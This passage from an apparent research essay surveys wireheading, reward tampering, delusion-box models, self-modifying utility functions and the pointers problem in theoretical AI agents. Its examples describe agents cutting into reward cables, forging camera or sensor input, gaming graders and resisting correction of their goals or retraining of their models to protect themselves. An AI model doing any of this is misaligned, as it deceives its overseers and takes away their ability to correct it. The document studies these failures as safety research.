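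Assuming a perfect evaluator reduces the hard problem to the easy one, because the evaluator returns the true value of a world full of drugged people, which is presumably low however satisfied they are. But the agent could still misuse the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator is a machine in another building that sends its scores back by cable. An agent with the goal of receiving high scores could interfere with the cable before submitting its plans, and would be a reward maximiser again. To prevent this, the decision rule has to use scores only to judge plans, and never treat a high score as an outcome for a plan to bring about.

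### Will the agent keep its utility function?

An observation-utility agent uses its current utility function to compare plans. If the agent is embedded, one of its actions might replace that function, and the new function would then guide its later actions. It might change the function to return 1 for everything, much as the reward maximiser rewrote the box.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studied when an agent would do this. The agents in the paper can, unrealistically, replace their utility function with any other at every step. In one example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board.

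Everitt and his co-authors compared three ways of calculating the value of such a command:

- A **hedonistic agent** scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant agent** scores the future with its current function, but overlooks the effect of the command on its own later moves.
- A **realistic agent** also scores the future with its current function, and correctly predicts that its later moves will follow whatever function it has by then.

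To illustrate the difference, suppose good play earns an average utility of 0.6 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and the agent discounts each later move by a factor of 0.9. A steady utility of 1 per move is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Once the agent has typed the command, it is equally satisfied with every position, so it plays carelessly.

| Agent | Value it gives to playing on | Value it gives to the command |
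|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The paper proves that this agent can do no better than setting its utility to the maximum, and warns that it could then care only about surviving to enjoy its false success. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident. The realistic agent refuses because, by its present standard, typing the command would make it lose almost all its future games.

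Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. The theorem about realistic agents makes this precise. If such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version will also choose optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations its own actions lead to. The agent may still rewrite parts of itself, for instance to run faster. Its designers do not have to add a penalty for self-modification to its goals.

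The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility depends directly on the changes it makes to itself. It also covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. That would leave the utility function the same but give it false input.

Having a utility function is therefore not enough. The agent must also apply its present function to the future and foresee how it would act under a different one. Heinisch's essay shows how easily a designer can miss this. Heinisch considers an agent whose utility function may change from one step to the next, and tests it with Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent maximum utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same default action. Two versions of the hedonistic agent can fall for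 this bargain. One judges everything by the function it will have at the end, and always accepts. The other, which Heinisch tentatively preferred, adds up the utility it will experience at each step, and accepts when the bargain offers enough utility.

A realistic agent with a perfect evaluator as its utility function would protect the right goal, but it would protect a faulty function just as firmly. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback, because designers who find a mistake in the function will want to correct it and the agent will resist.

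### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues later looked for agents that accept such corrections. Their paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), examines systems in which a program called the reward function computes a reward from the state of the world. In their running example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks.

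Two numbers in the reward function set the value of a rock and the value of a diamond, and each can be +1 or −1. They start out reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the numbers. The agent can avoid the correction by walking around the user, or flip a number itself by stepping on either of two special tiles.

The grid holds one diamond and two rocks. If the agent avoids the user and pushes in both rocks, it gets a reward of 2 per step. If it accepts the correction and pushes in only the diamond, it gets 1. An optimal reward maximiser sets both numbers to +1 and pushes in everything, which gets it 3.

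#### The diagram

The paper analyses these choices with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows the agent's actions, the states of the world and the rewards as points joined by arrows, and an arrow means that whatever is at its tail can affect whatever is at its head. For the grid, two of the paths from the agent's first action to its next reward are:

- first action → next state of the grid → next reward
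- first action → next reward function → next reward

The user wants the agent to earn reward by moving objects, as in the upper path, rather than by tampering, as in the lower path, where it steps on a tile or avoids the user. The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path from one of its actions to a reward. So if a designer removes every such path through the reward function, the agent has no reason to tamper with it. If a path remains, the agent might have a reason to tamper, but it doesn't necessarily have one.

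The designer can remove the lower path by having the agent score all predicted states with the reward function it has when it chooses. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation, and they trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a machine that could rewrite all of its own code. No action can affect the current reward function, because it already exists when the agent chooses, and later reward functions no longer affect the score.

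One longer path remains:

- first action → next reward function → second action → later state → later reward

The next reward function will guide the agent's second action, and that action affects states the agent already cares about. An agent that takes this into account behaves like the realistic chess player. It collects rocks, and it avoids both the user and the tiles so that its later actions will serve its present goal.

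The designer can remove this path too, by having the agent plan as though its present function would also choose all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to seek out or avoid the user. It plans only to collect rocks, but it passes the user on the way, receives the correction and collects diamonds from then on, as the user intended.

An agent that ignores future changes to its utility function can end up with a worse result by its present one. A comment under Heinisch's essay describes an agent that sends A or B twice. Its present function gives 10 to AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB, but between the two choices something will swap the values of AA and AB. An agent that ignores the swap sends A, expecting to send A again. By the second choice it prefers AB, so it sends B and ends with a result worth −1 by its original function. An agent that foresees the swap sends B both times,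 which is worth 1.

According to Everitt and his co-authors, the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. An agent with a perfect evaluator seems to need only protection, because the evaluator has no errors to correct. But if the team that installed it isn't sure the agent's copy is intact, they have good reason to want an agent that accepts changes, even at the risk that someone replaces a correct function with a worse one.

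#### Where the paths can return

These results assume that there are no causal links beyond the arrows in the diagrams. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not which reward function is installed.

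If an agent foresees changes to its goals, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and his colleagues accept that real systems may not fully meet these conditions. Their analysis also assumes the agent has clearly defined channels for actions and observations, which an embedded agent lacks, and it leaves open where a good reward function would come from.

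### An agent unsure of its own utility function

Dewey's rule assumes the agent can compute *U*. In practice, an agent may have a correct definition of its utility function but not know the function's value for a given future, because the calculation is too long. It then has to guess the value, and Demski found that this guessing can reintroduce wireheading.

In his example, the definition says that the value of a future is whatever an imagined ideal society would decide after long reflection. Nobody in the real world can bribe or drug its members, since they exist only in the definition. But a society that reflects for long enough might build advanced AI and ask it for advice, so the society could contain a copy of the agent.

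If the copy reasons exactly as the agent does, the two will make the same kind of choice. The agent can then consider a policy of persuading any society it advises to give every future a value of 1. If it adopts this policy, so does the copy, which persuades the imagined society. Every future is then worth 1 to the agent by definition, while the cure would have been worth only 0.8. The agent has used its utility function exactly as Dewey's rule requires, without changing any real device.

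The policy's appeal depends largely on how the agent reasons about copies of itself. If it counts only what its actions physically cause, the copy's advice is a fixed fact it doesn't know, and the agent gains nothing from the policy. If it treats its own choice as determining what every copy chooses, the policy looks very attractive. Many decision theorists favour the second kind of reasoning in other cases, such as cooperating with an exact copy of oneself, so a designer can't dismiss it as a simple mistake.

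A perfect evaluator avoids the example in its original form, because the agent can ask how good a future is instead of guessing. Even if the agent did guess, its choice would not change the answer unless the true value of the world depended on what some imagined advisers said. This reply works only if the evaluator is available for every plan the agent considers. If it could score only a thousand plans a day, the agent would have to estimate the remaining scores. Those estimates could be wrong, but the agent still couldn't change the true scores. The example is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to build a substitute for the oracle by defining value as the outcome of an ideal process.

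### Do high scores attract bad plans?

The researcher Alex Turner objects to designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another part grades them. He argues that an agent searching for the plan with the highest grade is also searching for plans that the grader overrates, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find one. This problem doesn't depend on the agent tampering with the grader.

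Suppose a grader scores a million plans correctly except for ten worthless ones, which it gives a perfect 1. No other plan scores that high. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of three random plans will choose one of the ten about three times in 100,000, while an agent that picks from all million will choose one of them every time.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, and the other cares about working hard. The child who cares about the mother's judgement has a reason to look for anything that would fool her. The child who cares about the work can also make mistakes, but isn't looking for them. Turner concludes that designers should not build agents that aim for a high evaluation, even when the evaluation happens before the agent acts.

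A perfect evaluator gives the ten worthless plans low scores. Of the plans submitted, the one that leads to the best future scores highest, so a harder search can only improve the result. Turner accepts that graders this robust could exist in principle, but thinks nobody will find one. He was about 95 per cent confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the planner. Because these estimates are about graders that people could train, they are reasons to doubt substitutes for the oracle, but not the oracle itself.

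Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that Turner's alternative avoids the problem, because someone still has to give an agent the right values, and that can go wrong too. If trainers want an agent to care about diamonds but mistakenly reward it for producing a picture of diamonds, it may come to value such pictures and use all its intelligence to pursue them. Shah also doesn't think an agent becomes safe by considering only two or three plans, since something had to select those plans from all the possible ones. He thinks a fair comparison has to weigh the risk of fooling a grader against the risk of instilling slightly wrong values.

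Part of Turner's objection still applies to a perfect evaluator, because the evaluator grades a description that the agent supplies. Under Dewey's rule, the agent's predictions determine the description, and the agent isn't rewarded for making them rosier. But an agent whose goal is a high score could plan to do nothing and submit a description of a world without disease. The evaluator would correctly give the described world a high score.

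## Could the agent be satisfied by false observations?

An observation-utility agent scores predicted futures with the utility function it has now, so it gains nothing from rewriting the device that computes value. But the function still needs input, which the agent may be able to falsify. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The car still has its original goal, and its function for checking whether it has arrived still works correctly, but the function receives a false position.

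False observations can satisfy an agent even if its evaluator is perfect. Suppose the agent describes each future by the film its cameras would record. One plan restores a river delta, and another hangs a painted screen in front of every camera. Both films show a healthy delta. If the evaluator takes the film as a description of the world, it will correctly rate a world with a healthy delta as good, and both plans will get the same rating. The agent will then choose the painted screens because that plan takes less effort.

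### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this possibility a formal model. They divided the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a delusion box, which stands between that world and the agent. Each step works like this:

1. The agent sends out an action with two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box.
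2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation.
3. The box runs the program on that observation and passes the result to the agent.

At first the delusion box passes everything on unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that part of its action controls the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe this. The sheet of paper in front of the magic box's camera is a crude delusion box whose program replaces every incoming number with a 1.

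Ring and Orseau then compared four agents that all plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they count as utility and how much weight they give each future step.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show the goal has been reached, preferably soon | Produces those observations |
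| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out as many possible worlds as it can | Does not use it consistently |

#### The reward-seeker

Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects from honest work. Programming the box is worth at least *p*, because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Honest work is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent assumes it would earn the maximum reward of 1 without a box. Programming the box is therefore worth more when *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*).

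If honest work gives a reward of 0.7, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 77 per cent sure that the box exists. A higher reward for honest work raises this threshold, but the agent can become as certain as it needs to by exploring.

#### The goal-seeker

This agent receives no reward. It applies a fixed utility function to the observations it predicts, much as Dewey's rule prescribes, but it still uses the box.

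Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. Suppose the agent could forge the evidence in three steps, while the honest route takes ten. The forgery is worth 1/8 if the box exists, and the honest route is worth 1/1,024. The agent should therefore choose the box once its probability exceeds 1/128, or just under 1 per cent. The threshold is this low because the discount is steep. An agent that lost only 1 per cent of the value per step would have to be about 93 per cent sure that the box exists, but with enough exploration it could become that confident too.

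#### The prediction-seeker

A wrong prediction rules out at least half, weighted by probability, of the worlds that fitted the agent's record so far. An agent in a simple world soon stops making mistakes, but a complex world can keep surprising it for a long time. Once the prediction-seeker believes there is a box, it can make the box output an endless string of zeros and predict zeros.

The prediction-seeker and the goal-seeker have to replace their real observations with false ones, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeker only has to overwrite one number, its reward, so it can still see the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason.

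#### The knowledge-seeker

The agent learns nothing about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. If it looked only at such output, it would leave open many possible worlds that it could have ruled out by looking outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeker behaves as its designers expected, and that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

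The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because its goal is to gain information, but that goal takes no account of how good the world is, which is a drawback in an answer to the oracle problem. The agent would flood a valley rather than cure a disease if the flood would teach it more.

Later experiments showed that some knowledge-seekers can get stuck even when there is no delusion box. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran several of them in a small simulated maze containing a dispenser that gave a reward at random 75 per cent of the time. Two agents closely related to Ring and Orseau's, which look for observations they consider improbable, found the dispenser and stopped exploring because they could never fully predict its next result. A third agent, which valued observations only for what they taught it about the maze, explored much more. If a delusion box could produce random noise, the first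 two agents would have a reason to use it.

### When the world can change the agent

So far the agents can use the box without risk, because nothing in the inner environment can harm them. Ring and Orseau's second model removes this protection by placing the agent's code in the inner environment, where events can alter it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the code. At every step the agent also proposes the code it wants to run next, and the environment returns the code that will actually run.

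To see what this does to the reward-seeker, Ring and Orseau defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is the original and 0 otherwise. They then considered a case in which the reward-seeker's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box show a reward of 0.

While its code is intact, the reward-seeker programs the box to show a 1. If something turns it into the simpleton, it gets 0 from then on. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is how the survival agent calculates its utility. Two agents with the same utilities, horizon and knowledge make the same choices, so the best reward-seeker behaves like the survival agent. Even if the reward originally came from a perfect oracle, the state of the world matters to this agent only as far as it affects the agent's safety.

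The argument applies to agents that already know their environment, and it assumes that a forged reward does not hide true information about threats. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to eventually behave similarly, but they did not prove this. The same logic applies to Cohen's agent that builds a fortress around its camera, except that this agent has to protect the camera as well as its own program.

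The goal-seeker has a harder choice, because it can't look out for danger while it watches forged observations. It may first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeker faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to survive, but new information causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but it gets no benefit from surviving if it learns nothing.

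Concern for survival can also stop an agent from learning. Suppose that whenever the survival agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent will never take that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

### A tile with the largest possible reward

Aslanides's software, AIXIjs, runs simplified versions of AIXI in a web browser. In one demonstration, a reward-seeking agent searches a grid for a dispenser. One blue tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later observation contains a reward of about nine quadrillion, the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle.

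The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until the blue tile is within six steps, then goes straight to it. After that, it stops pursuing the dispenser or anything else, because all its actions bring the same enormous reward.

The agent turned towards the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have predicted what the tile would do. The demonstration therefore shows what a planning agent does with such an opportunity, but not whether it would discover one. The reward was so large that nothing else on the grid could outweigh it, and Aslanides built the demonstration to illustrate the point rather than test it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami later used the same software in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019) to try out various ways such agents can wirehead.

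*Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes direct interference with the reward signal from interference with the inputs to a reward function. Only an embedded agent can tamper with the machinery that carries its own reward, but an agent that sees only part of its world can forge its inputs even if it stands outside that world. Alexei, the player in front of the screen, cannot rewrite his own brain from inside the game, but he could hang a picture in front of a security camera in the game if his score depended on what that camera recorded.

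### Utility from a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed a way for agents to avoid the delusion box without giving up ordinary goals. The agent infers a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then calculates utility from the state of the world in that model instead of directly from its observations. Hibbard compares this to watching a film on television. The film changes what viewers see, but they don't believe the events are happening, so they have no reason to treat a happy ending as good news about real people.

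In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent directly observes a true-or-false value, which we can picture as a lamp in another room that is on or off. A coin toss sets the lamp's state every four minutes. The agent has a camera pointing at the lamp, and each minute it sets a switch to guess whether the lamp will be on a minute later. A correct guess has a utility of 1 and a wrong guess 0. The agent can also replace the camera's picture with any picture it likes.

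During a training period, the agent learns how the lamp and the picture are related. If it replaces the picture for a minute or two and then restores the camera, the lamp reappears in the state it had before. Something other than the picture must have stored that state, so the agent's model comes to include both the lamp and its picture.

With an accurate camera, the agent is right for three minutes out of four and has to guess in the fourth. Its average utility is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.875. If it keeps a false picture in place, it loses track of the lamp and is right only half the time. An agent that got its utility from matching the picture would do much better with a false one, because it could make the picture agree with its switch every time.

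| Utility comes from | Honest camera | False picture |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's agent therefore leaves the camera alone, but only because it needs the information. During the minutes when the lamp cannot change, a false picture would do it no harm. Hibbard notes that in a world without chance events, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. Such an agent would have no reason to use the delusion box or to avoid it.

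#### A function that ignores the forgery

Hibbard worked through two examples but did not prove a result for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter (2016) gave a short general argument in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the state of the world into an inner state and a setting of the delusion box. If the utility function gives each inner state the same value whatever the box's setting, the setting makes no difference when the agent adds up the possible outcomes of a plan, so the agent has no incentive to delude itself. If the box can change the utility of a state by at most 0.01, it can change the value of a plan by at most the same amount.

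A utility function can depend on the state of the world and still give a high value to false observations, because the box is part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter describe a function that calculates an inner reward and then changes it however the box is set to change it. This function gives its highest value to any state in which the box turns every reward into a 1.

A perfect evaluator would not mistake false observations for a better world. A delta does not become healthier because a camera shows a healthy one, and if the false picture also deceives people, the world may be worse. But the agent must give the evaluator a description of the delta and the painted screen, not just the camera footage, so it needs a model that represents both. In Hibbard's approach, the designers must also specify in advance which object in the agent's future model they care about, and that model may contain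 nothing that matches their specification.

### From false observations to altered beliefs

Everitt and colleagues tested Hibbard's idea on paper with a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent now sees only four nearby squares, and a reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by returning to the tile until fake diamonds fill its view, then walking to the goal area.

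If the agent and the reward function share a camera, faking the camera's images can hurt the agent, because it may need the information it covers up. Separate cameras are more dangerous, because the agent can fake what the reward function receives and still see the world accurately. This is the situation of an agent that watches the magic box through one camera and the rest of the world through others.

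One remedy is a reward function based on the entire record of actions and observations. It could reward the agent only for moving one step up, then stepping right, then stopping, which are the moves that bring in the diamond. An agent that forged its observations would get no reward, because the record would contain the wrong moves. But designers who knew the right moves could program the agent to make them.

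The more practical remedy is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs. The agent uses a predictive model to summarise its record as a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for where the diamond is, and the reward function scores that state. A fake diamond doesn't necessarily raise the score, because the agent's record includes the visit to the special tile. The agent can also clear its view later, so predicting well requires keeping track of the real diamond.

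However, the agent may now be able to raise its reward by changing its belief state. Suppose the belief state is a pair of numbers, and the reward is the first number, which is meant to be the probability that the diamond is in the goal area. The agent is 90 per cent sure that the diamond is elsewhere, so the pair is (0.1, 0.9) and the reward is 0.1. If the agent modifies its model to write the numbers in the opposite order, the pair becomes (0.9, 0.1) and the reward rises to 0.9. The agent gets this higher reward without moving the diamond or forming a false belief about where it is.

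To prevent this, the agent can score all future situations with the belief states that its present model would produce. It then gains nothing by swapping the numbers in a later model. But if the agent also foresees that a later model will guide its later actions, it has a reason to protect its present model, and it may resist further training even if that would make its predictions more accurate. A designer can avoid this by having the agent plan as though its present model would stay in use. Everitt and his co-authors found that such an agent has no reason to influence its future model, as long as the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

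The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can look for ways to form those beliefs.

### What recent work on AIXI adds

An embedded agent stores its beliefs in the same world as its camera, so people or other programs may be able to read or change them. A full theory of such an agent would have to explain how it predicts a world that contains its own reasoning. Work in 2025 made some progress on this but did not solve the delusion box problem.

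In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter found a partial fix for the agent that can fail to predict observations that just repeat its own actions. The agent's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. If it rescales them to add up to 1, it will eventually predict any deterministic environment correctly, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter think a similar result is unlikely to hold in environments with chance events, but the question is still open.

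Wyeth and Hutter also discuss a more extreme model by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Nothing separates this agent from its world, so the model seems to include every problem of embeddedness. But it assumes so little about the agent that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

When an agent's probabilities add up to less than 1, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of its own chance of death. In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing part as ignorance about what comes next. One of their examples shows that the choice between these interpretations can matter a lot.

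An agent can take two actions. The safe action always brings a reward of 1. The risky action brings a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the agent's interaction with the world ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts for half, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is therefore worth 1. If the interaction ending means death, with no further reward, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 on average, so the agent chooses the safe action.

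Now suppose the agent treats the missing probability as ignorance and pessimistically assumes it will get the worst possible rewards from that point on. The worst reward in this example is 1, not 0, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it, even though the probabilities haven't changed.

An agent's concern for survival depends partly on the value it gives to a record that stops. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the reward-seeker protects its code because the simpleton gets 0 forever. In Wyeth and Hutter's framework, a designer can assign a utility directly to a record that ends early, which could in principle give the agent less reason to avoid ending, but the danger of a forged record would remain.

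Wyeth and Hutter also proved that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function in their class. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference to the total. Without it, there may be no best plan. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/*t* at step *t*. The agent should press the button eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. A perfect oracle might cause the same problem if the true value of the world gave full weight to events no matter how late they happened.

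The wider class of utility functions includes some that an agent could satisfy with forged observations. It also includes functions like Hibbard's, which calculate utility from the agent's model. The agent infers that model from the record of its actions and observations, so utility calculated from the model is also a function of the record. The framework therefore covers both agents that use the delusion box and agents that avoid it, and designers still have to choose a function that an agent can't satisfy with forged observations.

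### When the agent cannot recognise a delusion

Demski suggested that the delusion box, like wireheading, has an easy and a hard form. In the easy form, the agent's model includes the box, and the agent's utility depends on the modelled world. The agent knows that what it would see through the box isn't real, so it has no reason to use the box. If it receives false observations by accident, it gains no utility from them as long as it knows they are false.

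The hard form of the problem arises because nobody can give the agent a perfect model of the real world. The agent may fail to recognise that a plan would produce false evidence. Demski calls such cases "generalized delusion boxes" and asks how designers could guarantee that an agent avoids them.

Suppose the agent has learned that a delta is healthy whenever satellite pictures show a green coast, which has been true in every case so far. It considers a plan to spread a fast-growing weed along the shore. Its model predicts a green coast and therefore a healthy delta, and the evaluator correctly gives a healthy delta a high value. So the agent spreads the weed, without intending to deceive itself.

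A more thorough search makes such mistakes more likely, for the same reason that Turner expects it to find plans that a grader overrates. A perfect evaluator doesn't prevent them, because it scores the outcome the agent predicts, even when that prediction is wrong.

Hibbard's agent at least has a reason to look for the mistake, because it does better when it knows the real state of the delta. It might send a boat to check before relying on the pictures. This won't help if it never thinks of the possibility, or if no observation available to it could reveal the difference. But if it learned that the green was only weed, the agent would stop spreading it. The agent with the sheet of paper knows that the number in front of its camera is false, but leaves the paper there anyway.

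## How would the agent describe a possible world to the oracle?

An agent that predicts the future correctly still has to give the oracle a description of the world it predicts. Its prediction comes from a model, which in a trained system may consist of billions of numbers that nobody has labelled. Something has to translate the model's prediction into a description, and the oracle can't ensure that the translation is correct.

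If the evaluator can't read the description, the agent gets no answer. A readable but wrong description is worse, because the agent gets a score for the wrong world. Suppose the agent's model correctly predicts that a dam will leave the delta's water clear because nearly everything living in it has died. The translation includes the clear water but omits the reason for it, so it describes a healthy delta. The evaluator correctly values a healthy delta at 0.8, but the dam would lead to a world worth 0.3. The agent builds the dam, even though its prediction and the evaluator's score were both correct. The agent that spread weed along the shore made a different mistake, because its prediction was wrong.

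### When a better model drops the goal

The translation also has to keep working as the agent learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Its new model predicts better but may not contain atoms, so the goal may refer to things that are no longer in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world.

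AIXI avoids such crises because its goal concerns only the reward it receives through its input channel, which stays the same whatever it believes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent may manipulate its reward. Agents that calculate utility from a model of the world, as Hibbard proposed, must deal with such crises.

De Blanc's proposal keeps the old utility function and builds a map from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The value of a new state *s* is then an average over the old states *o* that it might correspond to:

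*U*new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*old(*o*)

Here φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability with which the map matches *s* to *o*. To find this map, a program also builds a second one from the old model to the new, and looks for the pair that makes the two models agree best. For every action, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating that result back should give the same prediction as using the new model directly. The old model should also expect the same sensor readings from the translated state as the new model expects from the original. The program makes the same comparisons in the opposite direction, adds up the mismatches, and gradually adjusts both maps to reduce the total.

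In de Blanc's example, an agent believes its corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program and the values that map gives for two goals: de Blanc's, and standing on the third of the four squares.

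| Square in the new model | Match in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The map handles de Blanc's goal as most people would, since the agent still goes to the right end. The other goal is harder because the third of four squares is one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and in the longer corridor those descriptions fit different squares. The map favours the square next to the right end because that makes the models' predictions agree, regardless of which square the programmer cared about.

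Even the best map loses information. If the agent steps right from the middle of the five squares, it arrives at the fourth. A prediction made by mapping into the old model and back gives the fourth square a probability of only 36 per cent, and the right end about 50 per cent. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of hidden states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

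A perfect evaluator never has to revise its idea of what is good, but the agent would need a similar map to translate its model of the world into descriptions for the evaluator. If the evaluator accepted only descriptions of four-square corridors, an agent that had discovered a fifth square would still have to describe its position in terms of four squares.

### Goals that refer to people's own models

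In the corridor example, a programmer wrote the goal. Goals that come from people are harder to translate, because nobody has a list of the states in a person's model of the world. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people mostly value latent variables, which are inferred rather than observed directly. People observe the light that reaches their eyes, but they care about trees and about whether someone else is happy. They care about the things themselves, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they never find out whether that's true.

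These variables belong to a model that may be wrong. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make poor predictions if it uses that person's model, but a better model contains no ghosts. Wentworth uses the name "the pointers problem" for the task of finding what, if anything, such variables correspond to in the world, and considers it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

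People who learn that ghosts don't exist can perhaps stop trying to please them, but the case is harder if they had also used the ghosts to justify other values. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) imagines people who justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by saying that these please their ancestors' ghosts. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep the same values without the explanation, give up everything they had justified this way, or try to work out which values the belief had distorted. They may not trust their first reaction, and Demski thinks they would need philosophical help to choose.

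Demski's other example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a group of problems that reinforce each other, though people talk about it as one underlying condition. An AI with a detailed model of those problems might treat them better than any doctor, yet have no variable for depression. Demski doesn't want the AI to fall back on the cruder human model, and certainly doesn't want it to try to convince people that depression is cured. He also doubts that it should always use the closest available translation of the human concept, because sometimes no translation is good.

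*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two models. Suppose two cameras film the same lamp, and each picture has its own random speckles. Whether the lamp is on can be determined from either picture alone, and once you know it, seeing one picture doesn't help you predict the other. A variable with both properties is a natural latent, and any model that predicts the pictures well enough can express it. Such variables don't always exist, and the interesting ones usually meet the conditions only approximately. If poor sleep and low mood directly make each other worse, there may be no single variable that accounts for the link between them, and so no guarantee that the word "depression" can be translated from one model to the other.

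### An evaluator that accepts only physics

If the evaluator accepted only complete physical descriptions, much of Wentworth's problem would go away. Nobody would have to define happiness or depression for the agent, because the evaluator would return the true value of the arrangement of matter described, including the value of any happiness it contains.

A complete physical description would also avoid errors caused by the limits of human attention. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but few of the pictures show signs of it, so people rank that world about as high as one without the genocide. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. A complete physical description would include the killings.

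However, no embedded agent could write such a description, because the agent is smaller than its world. Its model contains something like "clear water", which fits an enormous number of physical worlds, so the agent would have to fill in the details. Suppose that half of the worlds that fit its prediction for a plan, weighted by probability, have a healthy delta and are worth 0.8, and the other half are worth 0.3. The plan's expected value is 0.55, less than that of a rival plan that is certain to give 0.6. If the agent always fills in the details of a healthy delta, the oracle returns 0.8 each time and the agent picks the worse plan.

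To avoid this, the agent has to know which physical worlds its variables stand for and how probable each one is, so it still has to translate between its model and physics. The agent's physics could also be out of date. Atoms would collapse under strictly classical physics, so an evaluator given a complete classical description of a thriving city could correctly report that everyone in it was about to die.

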